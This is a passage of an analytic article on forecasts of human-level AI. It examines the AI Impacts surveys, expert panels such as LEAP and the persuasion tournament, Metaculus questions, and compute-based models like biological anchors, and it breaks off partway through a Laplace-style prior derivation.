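Most respondents' answers don't fit a gamma curve exactly, because the curve has only two adjustable numbers and each respondent gave three answers. Software fits the closest curve, so the resulting forecast differs slightly from the one the respondent gave. A gamma curve also eventually reaches 100%, so it can't represent the view that the event may never happen.

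The choice of curve matters most when a person's answers all fall below 50%, because the 50% date must then be extrapolated. For someone who gives full automation a 7% chance within ten years, 13% within twenty and 29% within fifty, the closest gamma curve reaches 50% after about a century. A lognormal curve, another common choice for waiting times, fits the same answers nearly as well but reaches 50% after about 130 years.

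In the second step, AI Impacts averages the curves. For each year, the analysts add up the probabilities that all the individual curves give and divide by the number of people:

F̄(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%. Suppose five respondents have 50% dates that are 10, 15, 20, 100 and 500 years away, and a curve with k = 1 fits each of them. In thirty years, their curves are at 87.5%, 75%, 65%, 19% and 4%. The average is 50%, so the group's forecast is thirty years. Using the median of the five dates instead would give twenty years, and using their mean would give 129.

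Averaging the curves is a sensible compromise. The person who said 500 years makes the result later, but can't move it into the next century alone. The 2047 date is when the probability of HLMI, averaged over all respondents, reaches 50%. It is not the typical researcher's date, or the date by which half of researchers expected HLMI.

The 2016 survey shows roughly how large the difference is in real data. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the median answers for full automation of labour as 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for 50% and 200 years for 90%. The 50% median therefore falls in 2116, whereas the combined curve gives 2136. Part of that gap probably comes from the wording of the question, since only some respondents answered in a form that yields such medians.

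An average curve hides how much individual forecasts differ. The 2023 curve for HLMI would have reached 10% in 2027 if every researcher had given it a one in ten chance by then, or if a tenth of them had been certain of it and the rest had ruled it out. Grace and her colleagues plot a random sample of individual curves beside the average to show how widely they spread. The band of uncertainty around the average is narrower in 2023 than in 2022, but they warn that this is because the larger sample estimates the average more precisely, not because researchers agree more.

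The researchers may not have realized how much they disagreed. AI Impacts asked 671 of them how much they thought their view of the timing differed from the typical AI researcher's. 10% answered "a lot", and 44% answered "not much".

### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

AI Impacts randomly assigns each respondent one of two forms of the question. In the fixed-probabilities form, the respondent says how many years until HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. In the fixed-years form, the respondent gives the chance that HLMI will be feasible within a set number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. Someone with a settled opinion would give the same forecast in either form.

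The two forms produce very different curves. In 2023, the answers from people given fixed probabilities reached 50% after 17 years, and the answers from those given fixed years reached it after 34, so the headline date could have been about 2040 or about 2057. The fixed-years form also led to later dates in 2016 and 2022. This is a framing effect, meaning that the wording of the question changes the answer.

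Grace and her colleagues do not know which form of the question gives the more accurate answer, so they weight the two equally. That is reasonable without evidence for either, but it makes 2047 a compromise between two conflicting sets of answers. The answers probably conflict because many respondents had no date in mind and took hints from the question. Respondents asked when the chance will reach 90% must assume that it will, while those asked for the probability within ten years can start with a small number and raise it cautiously.

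The framing effect distorts the trend much less than the forecast date, because every round mixes the two forms of the question in the same way. Grace and her colleagues point out that even the later of the two 2023 results, 34 years, was shorter than the 2022 survey's combined result of 37 years. So researchers did expect HLMI sooner than they had a year earlier, although nobody can say to within a decade when they expected it.

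### Every task and every occupation

In the 2024 round, researchers gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task by 2042, but every occupation only by 2098. This gap of 56 years is the smallest so far. It was 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023.

No obvious difference between the two milestones justifies any such gap. An occupation consists of tasks, or is itself one large task. If unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation remains. Both milestones make an exception for work such as jury service, and respondents were told to think of feasibility for both. Consistent answers would put full automation at about the same date as HLMI, or earlier.

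The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, called the gap the weirdest part of the survey. He noted that, taken literally, the two dates imply that machines will do AI research better and more cheaply than people for two human generations before every occupation can be automated. Probably few researchers believe this. Different random groups answered the two questions, so the contradiction appears only when someone compares the averages.

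The preprint by Grace and colleagues offers several possible reasons, without settling on one:

- Only the people answering about HLMI had to assume that human science would continue without major disruption. Some of those answering about full automation may have allowed for a war or a ban.
- AI Impacts asked about full automation only after a series of questions about particular jobs. Respondents had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then to name an occupation that would be among the last to go.
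- "Occupation" may have made people think of physical work, which "task" did not.
- Some may have answered about adoption despite the instruction.

The disruption clause is unlikely to explain most of the gap, because respondents would have to think a lasting breakdown of science very probable. The series of questions about jobs seems a more likely explanation. Someone who has just named the occupation they think is hardest to automate will probably be cautious when the next question is about all occupations. Computer and mathematical work drew the most suggestions for the last occupation to be automated, with 91 answers, ahead of science with 77 and health care with 56. Many AI researchers therefore thought of jobs much like their own, whose difficulties they know in detail.

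AI Impacts based a third estimate on asking respondents how much of the progress towards human level in their own area of AI had happened since they began working in it. If someone said that a fifth of the progress had taken five years, the remaining four-fifths would take another twenty at the same speed. In 2023 the median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for full automation. The estimate is crude, because respondents had worked in their areas for a median of only five years and human level in one area is an easier goal than HLMI. It also assumes constant speed, which may make the projection too long, since 60% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field.

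The check gives some reason to trust the HLMI date more, but it doesn't justify ignoring the other answers. Hundreds of researchers considered when machines would be able to do every job, and their average forecast was in the next century. Anyone who cites the survey as showing that experts expect human-level AI by the early 2040s has chosen the wording that gives the early date, and a sceptic could just as accurately cite 2098 from the same survey.

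### Who answers, and when

About nine in ten of the people AI Impacts invited in 2024 did not reply. The argument over the surveys' credibility has largely been about whether the people who don't reply hold different opinions from those who do. Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Critics of AI Impacts instead point to its links with people worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, for example, connects concern about AI as an existential threat with the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as possible with limited resources.

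Grace answers the critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, mostly with figures from 2023. She argues that a 15% response rate is typical or even high for a survey of this kind. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but an expected rate of about 10% for lists of more than 20,000 people. Her team tried to get more replies, and a more representative range of respondents, by announcing the survey in advance, sending many reminders and paying people to take part. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress".

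Of the people who answered at least one question in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 95% reached the end, and on average 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. AI Impacts shows most questions to only a random fraction of respondents, so some questions get few answers, and these low counts have misled critics.

The team looked up details about many people who had not replied. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and those who did respond expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than everyone else. The survey's forecast is therefore slightly later than a representative sample would give. Correcting for this would move the date by only about a year, even if half of all researchers had studied in Asia.

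Grace concedes that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to take part. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about the social effects of machines smarter than people, and she treats this as a rough upper limit on the safety specialists' share. Most of her argument concerns the respondents' estimates of the risk of human extinction, which do not change when she leaves out everyone who has thought much about the subject. She does not report the same test for their forecast dates.

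These replies refute the charge that a handful of activists produced the results, but they are less helpful against a subtler bias. If researchers with a particular view of when AGI will arrive tended to ignore the email, the team would find that hard to detect, because it can look up where a researcher studied but not when that researcher expects AGI.

The survey also probably includes too few people from the companies that build the most advanced systems. AI Impacts draws its invitation list from published papers, and those companies have published less and less at the six venues. Portfolio reports that the survey's own researchers think such staff are underrepresented. If employees share the views of their company heads, this makes the survey's dates too late. But counting them in proportion might hardly change the average, because they are few among the thousands who publish on AI. The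 survey also lacks their knowledge of unreleased systems, which an equally weighted average would dilute anyway. Someone who trusts their forecasts most needs a separate survey of them, while someone who thinks their work makes them overconfident may prefer the sample as it is.

The age of the answers is a bigger problem for anyone using the latest results. AI Impacts published them about 21 months after collecting them, by which time the 2042 date was 16 years away instead of 18. The respondents, chosen because of papers from 2023, answered eight months before OpenAI released GPT-5 and more than a year before Claude's share of Anthropic's research work rose.

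Researchers may have changed their minds since the end of 2024. The date for HLMI moved five years earlier in the 14 months between the last two rounds, and at that rate it would have reached the mid-2030s by the autumn of 2026. This is an extrapolation, not a survey result, and opinion can also stay the same, as it did between 2016 and 2022. For now, 2042 is best treated as what researchers thought at the end of 2024.

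Grace sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable and recommends using them as rough estimates. She argues that they are still worth collecting because governments will act on somebody's guess about AI anyway, and the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than those of whoever is in charge. Grace and colleagues also acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. Armstrong and Sotala's point about the lack of feedback applies to these respondents as much as to the founders of the field. Averaging their forecasts cancels out errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that most of the field shares.

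### Whether present methods are enough

For a 2025 report on the future of AI research, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, surveyed 475 people, most of them academics. In response to one question, 76% said that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. This much-quoted result seems to contradict the shift towards earlier dates.

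AAAI asked whether scaling up present systems would produce AGI, not when AGI would arrive, though sceptics sometimes cite the result as if three-quarters of experts had said that AGI is far away. A respondent could think that larger versions of present systems will never be enough and still expect somebody to find the missing idea by 2030. Another could believe that scaling will work but take until 2060. The 76% figure is the share of respondents who think scaling is more likely to fail than succeed, not the probability that it will fail, and some of them may think failure only slightly more likely.

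The meaning of "current AI approaches" also changes over time. By early 2025, companies were training language models to reason through problems step by step, as well as making them larger. Respondents might have disagreed about whether this was a current approach or a new idea that goes beyond scaling. If AGI arrives through a series of such additions, people will disagree about whether the 76% were right.

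A small poll from October 2026 shows that some researchers believe both that AGI is near or already here and that it requires a fundamental breakthrough. The Romanian technology site Playtech, in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, reports that the news outlet Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to papers on AI. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. This is an easier milestone than HLMI, which includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people. Of the 103 respondents, 22.3% said that AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years, while 52.4% said that it requires a fundamental breakthrough.

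Those percentages correspond to 68 people who thought AGI had arrived or would arrive within five years, and 54 who thought it needed a breakthrough. Since only 103 took part, at least 19 must have said both, so they did not think that needing a breakthrough meant a long wait. An online poll of this size is weak evidence about the whole field, and its early dates may be due as much to the easier definition as to the progress since 2024.

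## Forecasting panels and prediction platforms

Forecasting panels and prediction platforms try to fix three faults in the AI Impacts surveys. AI Impacts asks most researchers for a date only once, the researchers gain nothing by being right, and no rule settles whether HLMI has arrived, which makes their answers hard to score. Panels and platforms give each question a resolution rule that states what must happen for the event to count. They also ask the same people again, so if the forecast date moves later, it is because someone changed their mind and not because different people answered.

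Some panels also recruit superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts. Most of them qualified by finishing in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). In a 2015 study cited in the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away, but nobody has comparable evidence for events thirty years away.

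### The persuasion tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament over four months in 2022. It recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and other dangers to humanity. Participants forecast first alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. The organizers gave prizes for explanations that helped other people forecast better.

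The organizers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for distant questions they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for correctly predicting other forecasters' answers. This gives them a reason to think hard, but it rewards accuracy only if the other forecasters are right.

One AGI question asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Müller's partner in the survey of 2012 and 2013, would affirm by a given year that AGI exists. Another asked for the date of "advanced AI", a single system that could do four things:

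- pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to expose it
- answer questions well across many fields of expertise
- solve programming problems of the kind set in job interviews
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in the equivalent of 100 hours' play or less

The median answers come from Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*:

| Group | Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Advanced AI (90% range) |
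|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% | 2060 (2035 to 2120) |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% | 2046 (2029 to 2097) |
| AI experts only | 9% | 46% | 87% | 2046 (2029 to 2100) |

Participants chose which questions to answer, and fewer than half of the superforecasters answered these. Only five AI experts answered the question about Bostrom and only nine answered the one about advanced AI, so the bottom row is very weak evidence.

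People who expected AGI sooner pointed to recent progress, to the chance that larger models would keep improving, and to wars that might start an AI arms race. Others replied that this gave too much weight to a few good years and that AGI would need new breakthroughs. Over months of argument, the standard deviation of the superforecasters' dates for advanced AI fell by 38%, while that of the AI experts' dates rose by 35%. The two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other subject in the tournament.

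A follow-up survey, without rewards or teamwork, produced much later dates. The median superforecaster gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, where AGI meant cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. Yet superforecasters had earlier given a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. The definitions may explain part of the difference, since Bostrom might accept a system that falls well short of replacing all labour.

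Some of the other answers were inconsistent in ways that no definition can explain. Superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would before 2100, even though the later period includes the earlier one. About 26% of them gave AGI at least an even chance by 2070, while 38% agreed that it would arise by the end of 2072. Among experts, the figures were 36% and 61%. Both groups had spent months on the subject, yet their answers still depended heavily on how the organizers asked the question.

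Choosing forecasters for accuracy doesn't settle the date either, because forecasters with strong records disagree. In January 2023 Samotsvety (2023), a team of such forecasters, gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030 and 63% by 2050. It defined AGI as a system that passes a demanding Turing test against a very able person who can consult experts. The tournament's definition of advanced AI also required passing a hard Turing test, but its superforecasters gave advanced AI only a 5% chance of arriving by 2035. ChatGPT was released between the two forecasts, which may explain some of the gap. Samotsvety also warns that its members who find AI important may have been more likely to take part.

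Hadshar does not claim that the tournament's superforecasters will prove more accurate than its experts. The superforecasters may be less prone to groupthink, but their records come mainly from short-range questions about politics and economics. They forecast recent AI progress less accurately than experts did, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

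### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The tournament ended in October 2022, so its forecasts record what participants thought just before ChatGPT was released. In June 2025 the same institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys its members every month. It began with 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions.

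LEAP gives some evidence on whether surveys of published researchers miss the views of people in industry. Murphy and colleagues found that the four kinds of expert gave much the same forecasts, with few statistically significant differences. This makes it less likely that a survey with more industry staff would give a very different date, but it doesn't rule that out. Only 20 of the 76 industry members worked for five leading companies, and staff at the others may know no more about unreleased models than professors do.

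The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions.

- In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, in all sectors, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by performance in 2025, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
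- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

A footnote to the same announcement describes the milestone differently, as a commercial system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Top performance is a higher standard than the 90th percentile, and "the vast majority" is vaguer than 90% of tasks in every occupation. The full definition is the one to use when comparing LEAP with other forecasts.

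Panelists estimated the probability that more than half of LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. They also gave the year they expected this to happen, if it does. The median expert gave a probability of 80% and a year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave a probability of 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The Forecasting Research Institute presents 2050 in a heading as the median forecast without stating the condition, so readers could easily misread it. The year is a conditional forecast, and the median expert gives its condition only an 80% chance of being met, so each conditional figure has to be multiplied by 0.8:

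| By the end of | Chance if the panel agrees before 2100 | Chance overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%. Since 62.5% is halfway between the conditional figures for 2050 and 2065, this happens around 2057 if the probability is spread evenly between those years. The date is approximate because the calculation treats the two medians as one person's answers, which they may not be. Even so, LEAP's figures do not give AGI an even chance of arriving by 2050.

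Even 2057 is surprisingly late compared with the AI Impacts date of 2042, since HLMI includes physical work and has to be cheaper than people. The wording of LEAP's question is a more likely reason than the panel's many economists and policy specialists, who don't seem to be more sceptical than its computer scientists. LEAP spells out every occupation, and the AI Impacts surveys also got much later dates when they asked about "occupations" rather than "tasks". LEAP's question also requires a majority of the panel to accept that AGI exists, which could happen years after somebody builds it. The institute has planned its surveys only through 2028, so it is unclear who would vote in 2057.

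Superforecasters no longer expect slower progress than experts on these questions. In the 2022 tournament, their date for advanced AI was 14 years later than the experts'. In 2026, their date for AGI was three years earlier than the experts', and they expected a model to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, compared with 2030 for the median expert. The 2022 and 2026 forecasts came from different people answering different questions, so comparing them can't show how much any individual forecaster's view changed.

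The panel can show such movement when it repeats a question. In the summer of 2025 and again in the eighth wave, members rated how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-point scale. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one point, and 11% lowered theirs by more than one point. Two one-off surveys would have recorded only the small rise in the averages. The AGI question has no earlier answers, so LEAP can't yet show whether its members' forecast dates are getting earlier.

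### A share of the panel reported as a probability

In its first wave, LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and finishes years of research in days or weeks. Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario and a 28% chance for the slow one.

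LEAP asked what percentage of its panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match. It did not ask for either chance. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) quotes the question and compares it with an election. A forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning, and the chance might well be 90%.

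The same answer can therefore come from people with very different beliefs. Suppose one expert thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% if it doesn't, so the average share she expects is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 15%, or about 23%. A colleague who thinks rapid progress has a 30% chance, and expects 75% of the panel to choose it if it happens and nobody otherwise, also arrives at about 23%. LEAP's scoring rule rewards both of them for giving that average. Readers can't work out either expert's probability from the 23%, and some respondents probably misread the question and gave a probability anyway.

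Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, defended the design by arguing that nobody can objectively score the question "Was progress rapid?", but the institute can count the panel's votes in 2030 and reward whoever predicted them best. That is a fair reason to ask about votes, but not to report the answers as probabilities. By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the report and its online announcement to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

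The correction doesn't address Bouchard's other complaint, that respondents had no option for stagnation. Even the slow scenario included AI that can handle about half of freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher, so it may have raised respondents' idea of what slow progress looks like. Murphy replied that "best matching" covers anything slower than the slow scenario, and that some people thought AI had already reached that scenario. Only an experiment with different scenarios could show how large the effect was. Bouchard cites an earlier survey by the institute as a reason not to assume it was small. In that survey, people who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median of 5%, while those who gave it as one in some number, and were shown examples such as lightning strikes, had a median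 of one in 15 million.

The AGI question in the eighth wave is also about what panelists will say, but it avoids the error. The answer is the chance that more than half of them will agree, which either happens or doesn't, so the 80% is a probability.

### Metaculus and its two questions

Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts. Users enter a probability curve, revise it whenever they like and earn points for accuracy once the question resolves. The site combines their curves into a "community prediction" using a model that, according to AI Impacts, gives some users' forecasts more weight than others. Recent forecasts also count for more than old ones. AI Impacts notes that people who expect AGI to kill everyone have no reason to bet on it in a betting market, because they would not live to collect their winnings. The same problem applies to points, which are also a weak incentive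 on questions that may stay open until about 2200.

Metaculus has two main AGI questions, both from 2020, and people often quote the date for one as if it answered the other. The easier one is Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020). An early version called the same target simply AGI. Under the rules in that version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested, and publicly known of?*, a single system must:

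- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots
- score at least 90% on a test of working out what the pronouns in tricky sentences refer to
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- learn *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play

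The system must also be unified, so four specialized programs bundled together would not count. It must be able, for example, to explain its answer to an exam question or describe its progress in the game.

The harder question is Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020). According to a copy of the rules on the betting site Manifold, the system must pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges, who can send images and audio as well as text. It must also do well on broad tests of knowledge and programming and, given a suitable robot body, assemble a complicated model car from instructions. Neither question requires the system to be able to do people's jobs, so a system could satisfy the easier one and still be useless in most offices.

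The medians have moved a good deal:

| Date of the forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | July 2032 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

In February 2021, Metaculus forecasters had predicted that the easier target would be met in 2036, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021). The tournament's definition of advanced AI falls between the two Metaculus targets in difficulty, yet in October 2022 its superforecasters expected advanced AI twenty years later than Metaculus forecasters expected the harder target.

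Between August 2025 and July 2026, the forecast date for weakly general AI slipped by 16 months, although AI systems improved throughout. The date for the harder target moved by only three months. This is evidence against the explanation that forecasters lost confidence in the technology, which should have delayed both dates.

The passing of time explains the slip better. In August 2025 the community gave weakly general AI a 25% chance of arriving by 9 January 2026, 50% by 19 April 2027 and 75% by 5 June 2030. If the probability was spread evenly within those periods, about 36% of it was on dates that had passed by late July 2026. Half of the remaining 64% falls before the middle of 2029. Forecasters who had learned nothing new should therefore have moved their median to 2029, but the Metaculus median was August 2028. If anything, forecasters had become slightly more optimistic. The forecast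 for the harder question had put much less probability on that year, so the year's passing affected it less.

The rules help explain why the question did not resolve that year. Current models have little trouble with the exam and the pronoun test, but the question resolves only when someone demonstrates a system that meets every condition, or its developers credibly state that it does. AI companies have little to gain by training their best model on a 1984 video game. The limit on SAT exams may be a bigger obstacle, since a model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more than ten of them. One trader in the Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet on "no" because of the game and the requirement for a unified system.

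If forecasters worry that nobody will bother with the test, they should assign some probability to it never taking place. Their August 2025 forecasts show a small sign of this. They gave a 2.3% chance that weakly general AI would come after 2200 or never, but only 1.4% for the harder target, which makes no sense as a judgement about the technology. The difference is slight, and the two questions attract different people, so it could also be noise.

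In the latest figures, from 26 October 2026, the forecast date for the easier question is nearly a year earlier than it was three months before, and the date for the harder one is about two years earlier. Neither the passing of time nor an awkward rule would move a forecast earlier, so forecasters seem to have become more impressed with the technology. Metaculus also showed a 25% chance that weakly general AI had arrived by 23 September, a month before the date of the forecast. Some of that 25% may come from users who haven't updated their curves. But the rules date the event from the first public description of a system that judges later accept, so a forecaster can believe without contradiction that an existing model already qualifies.

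On a third Metaculus question, about how long superintelligence will take to follow weak AGI, the median forecast is 28 months. Counting from September 2027, that gives January 2030, ten months before the site's date for the first general AI system. Medians can't strictly be added this way, and superintelligence might arrive before a robot can build a model car, as the general AI question requires. But only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,900 for the general AI system, and Metaculus doesn't require forecasts on different questions to agree.

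## Forecasts calculated from computing power, base rates and performance trends

A calculated forecast derives its date from stated inputs, so a reader who doubts one of them can change it and see how far the date moves. Survey respondents and Metaculus forecasters don't have to explain how they arrived at their dates. Forecasters have based calculations on the computing power of the brain, the rate at which ambitious research projects succeed, and the growing length of the tasks that AI systems can finish. Each calculation contains at least one guess, which often affects the date more than the measurements do.

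### Hardware to match the brain

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated the brain's computing power from the retina in *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998). The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs of the time needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer would need a billion instructions per second to do the retina's work. The brain is roughly 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching all of it would take 10¹⁴ instructions per second. He extended the trend in computer prices and concluded that cheap machines would be this powerful in the 2020s. In his earlier book *Mind Children* (1988), he had estimated 10¹³ and predicted that a supercomputer would match the brain by 2010 and a personal computer by 2030.

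In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil instead estimated the brain's computing power from its connections. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by about 2020. He predicted human-level AI for 2029, allowing several more years for the software, which he thought would come largely from studying the brain.

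The two estimates differ by a factor of 200, but if the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every eighteen months, that difference moves the forecast date by less than twelve years. Much of the method's appeal is that, under a steady exponential trend, even large errors about the brain have a limited effect on the date.

These forecasts can still fail if they are wrong about software. Both men assumed that programs able to use the hardware would follow soon after it. A graphics card that Nvidia sold for about $1,600 in 2022 performs roughly 8 × 10¹³ operations per second, close to Moravec's figure for the brain, but it did not give its owners a human-level machine. Moravec was optimistic because, he argued, AI had improved at about the pace at which researchers got faster computers. The success of very large neural networks since 2012 supports his view that more computing power brings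 progress, but it doesn't show that a particular amount is enough.

### Biological anchors

Neural networks learn their abilities through training, which takes vastly more computation than running the finished network for a second. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, therefore focused on training in her 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. She asked how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), and when somebody could afford it. She defined TAI as AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

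Nobody knows how much training such a machine needs, so Cotra took six guesses from biology and gave each a weight:

| Anchor | Amount of training it implies | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | The computation a brain performs in its first thirty years or so, about 10²⁴ operations | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Enough to train a network about as powerful as a brain, if it gets feedback after seconds or minutes of work | 20% |
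| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after weeks or years | 15% |
| Genome | Enough to train a network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | The computation performed by all nervous systems in evolutionary history, about 10⁴¹ operations | 10% |

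Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that none of these amounts would be enough. The lifetime figure comes from a brain performing 10¹⁵ operations per second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years. By her estimate, a dollar bought roughly 10¹⁷ operations in 2020. At that price, the lifetime figure would have cost $10 million and the evolution figure a trillion trillion dollars.

Cotra then projected how much computation people could afford. She assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the amount of computation needed every two to three years. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and double every two years until it reached 1% of American GDP. For each future year, she added up the probability she had assigned to amounts of computation that somebody could afford by then.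 The total reached 50% around 2050.

A simplified version of the calculation shows how sensitive the result is to the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. Suppose the amount of training that developers can afford doubles 1.3 times a year, with 0.4 of those doublings coming from cheaper computation, 0.5 from rising spending and 0.4 from better algorithms. If a machine needs a million times more training than anybody can afford today, that is about 20 doublings, or 15 years, provided that spending doesn't reach its ceiling first. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues later estimated, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), that better algorithms had been halving the computation needed for a given performance about every eight months, which is 1.5 doublings a year instead of 0.4. Using their estimate shortens the wait from 15 years to about eight.

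Cotra moved to earlier dates in *Two-Year Update on My Personal AI Timelines* (2022), putting her median at about 2040 and the chance of TAI by 2036 at 35%. She had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would count as transformative, which lowered the target, and that training with quick feedback might be enough. She also cited surprisingly fast progress. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts calculated from computing power now tend to center on the 2030s.

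Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that evolution, brains and computer programs use computation so differently that knowing how much one of them needed is almost no help in estimating how much another will need. He also argued that a single new idea could reduce the computation required by an unknown amount. He cited Moravec's 1988 calculation, which had produced a date of 2010, as a warning against relying on such comparisons.

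Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that he valued the report for putting bounds on the date and did not expect it to pinpoint a year. That is a reasonable defence, but the bounds are very wide. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, twenty times the lifetime figure, and GPT-4 was not AGI. Nobody will be able to afford the 10⁴¹ operations at the upper end for many decades. Nearly all the probability between these ends depends on the weights Cotra chose, which are her own judgements.

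Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent groups challenge the assumptions of influential computing-power models, as climate and economic modellers do with theirs. They also think that computing trends have predictive value, because hardware economics drives them and investors stake money on them. Both points seem right. Evidence supports the half of Cotra's calculation that estimates how much computing power developers can afford, and forecasters can correct it when a trend changes. But there is no comparable evidence for the other half, which estimates how much training is enough.

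### Chances inferred from past failure

In *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, asks how likely a person should consider AGI if they knew only when researchers began trying to build it and that no one had yet succeeded. He defines AGI as AI that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

The method extends a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century for judging how likely something is from how often it has happened before. Let f be the chance of success in the first year of trying, and define b = 1/f − 1. Each year of failure is mild evidence that the problem is hard, so the chance of success in the next year falls. After n years of failure it is

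1 / (b + n + 1)

With n = 0 this equals f, as it should. To find the chance of no arrival in the next m years, multiply together the chances of failure in each of them. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves

P(no arrival in the next m years) = (b + n) / (b + n + m)

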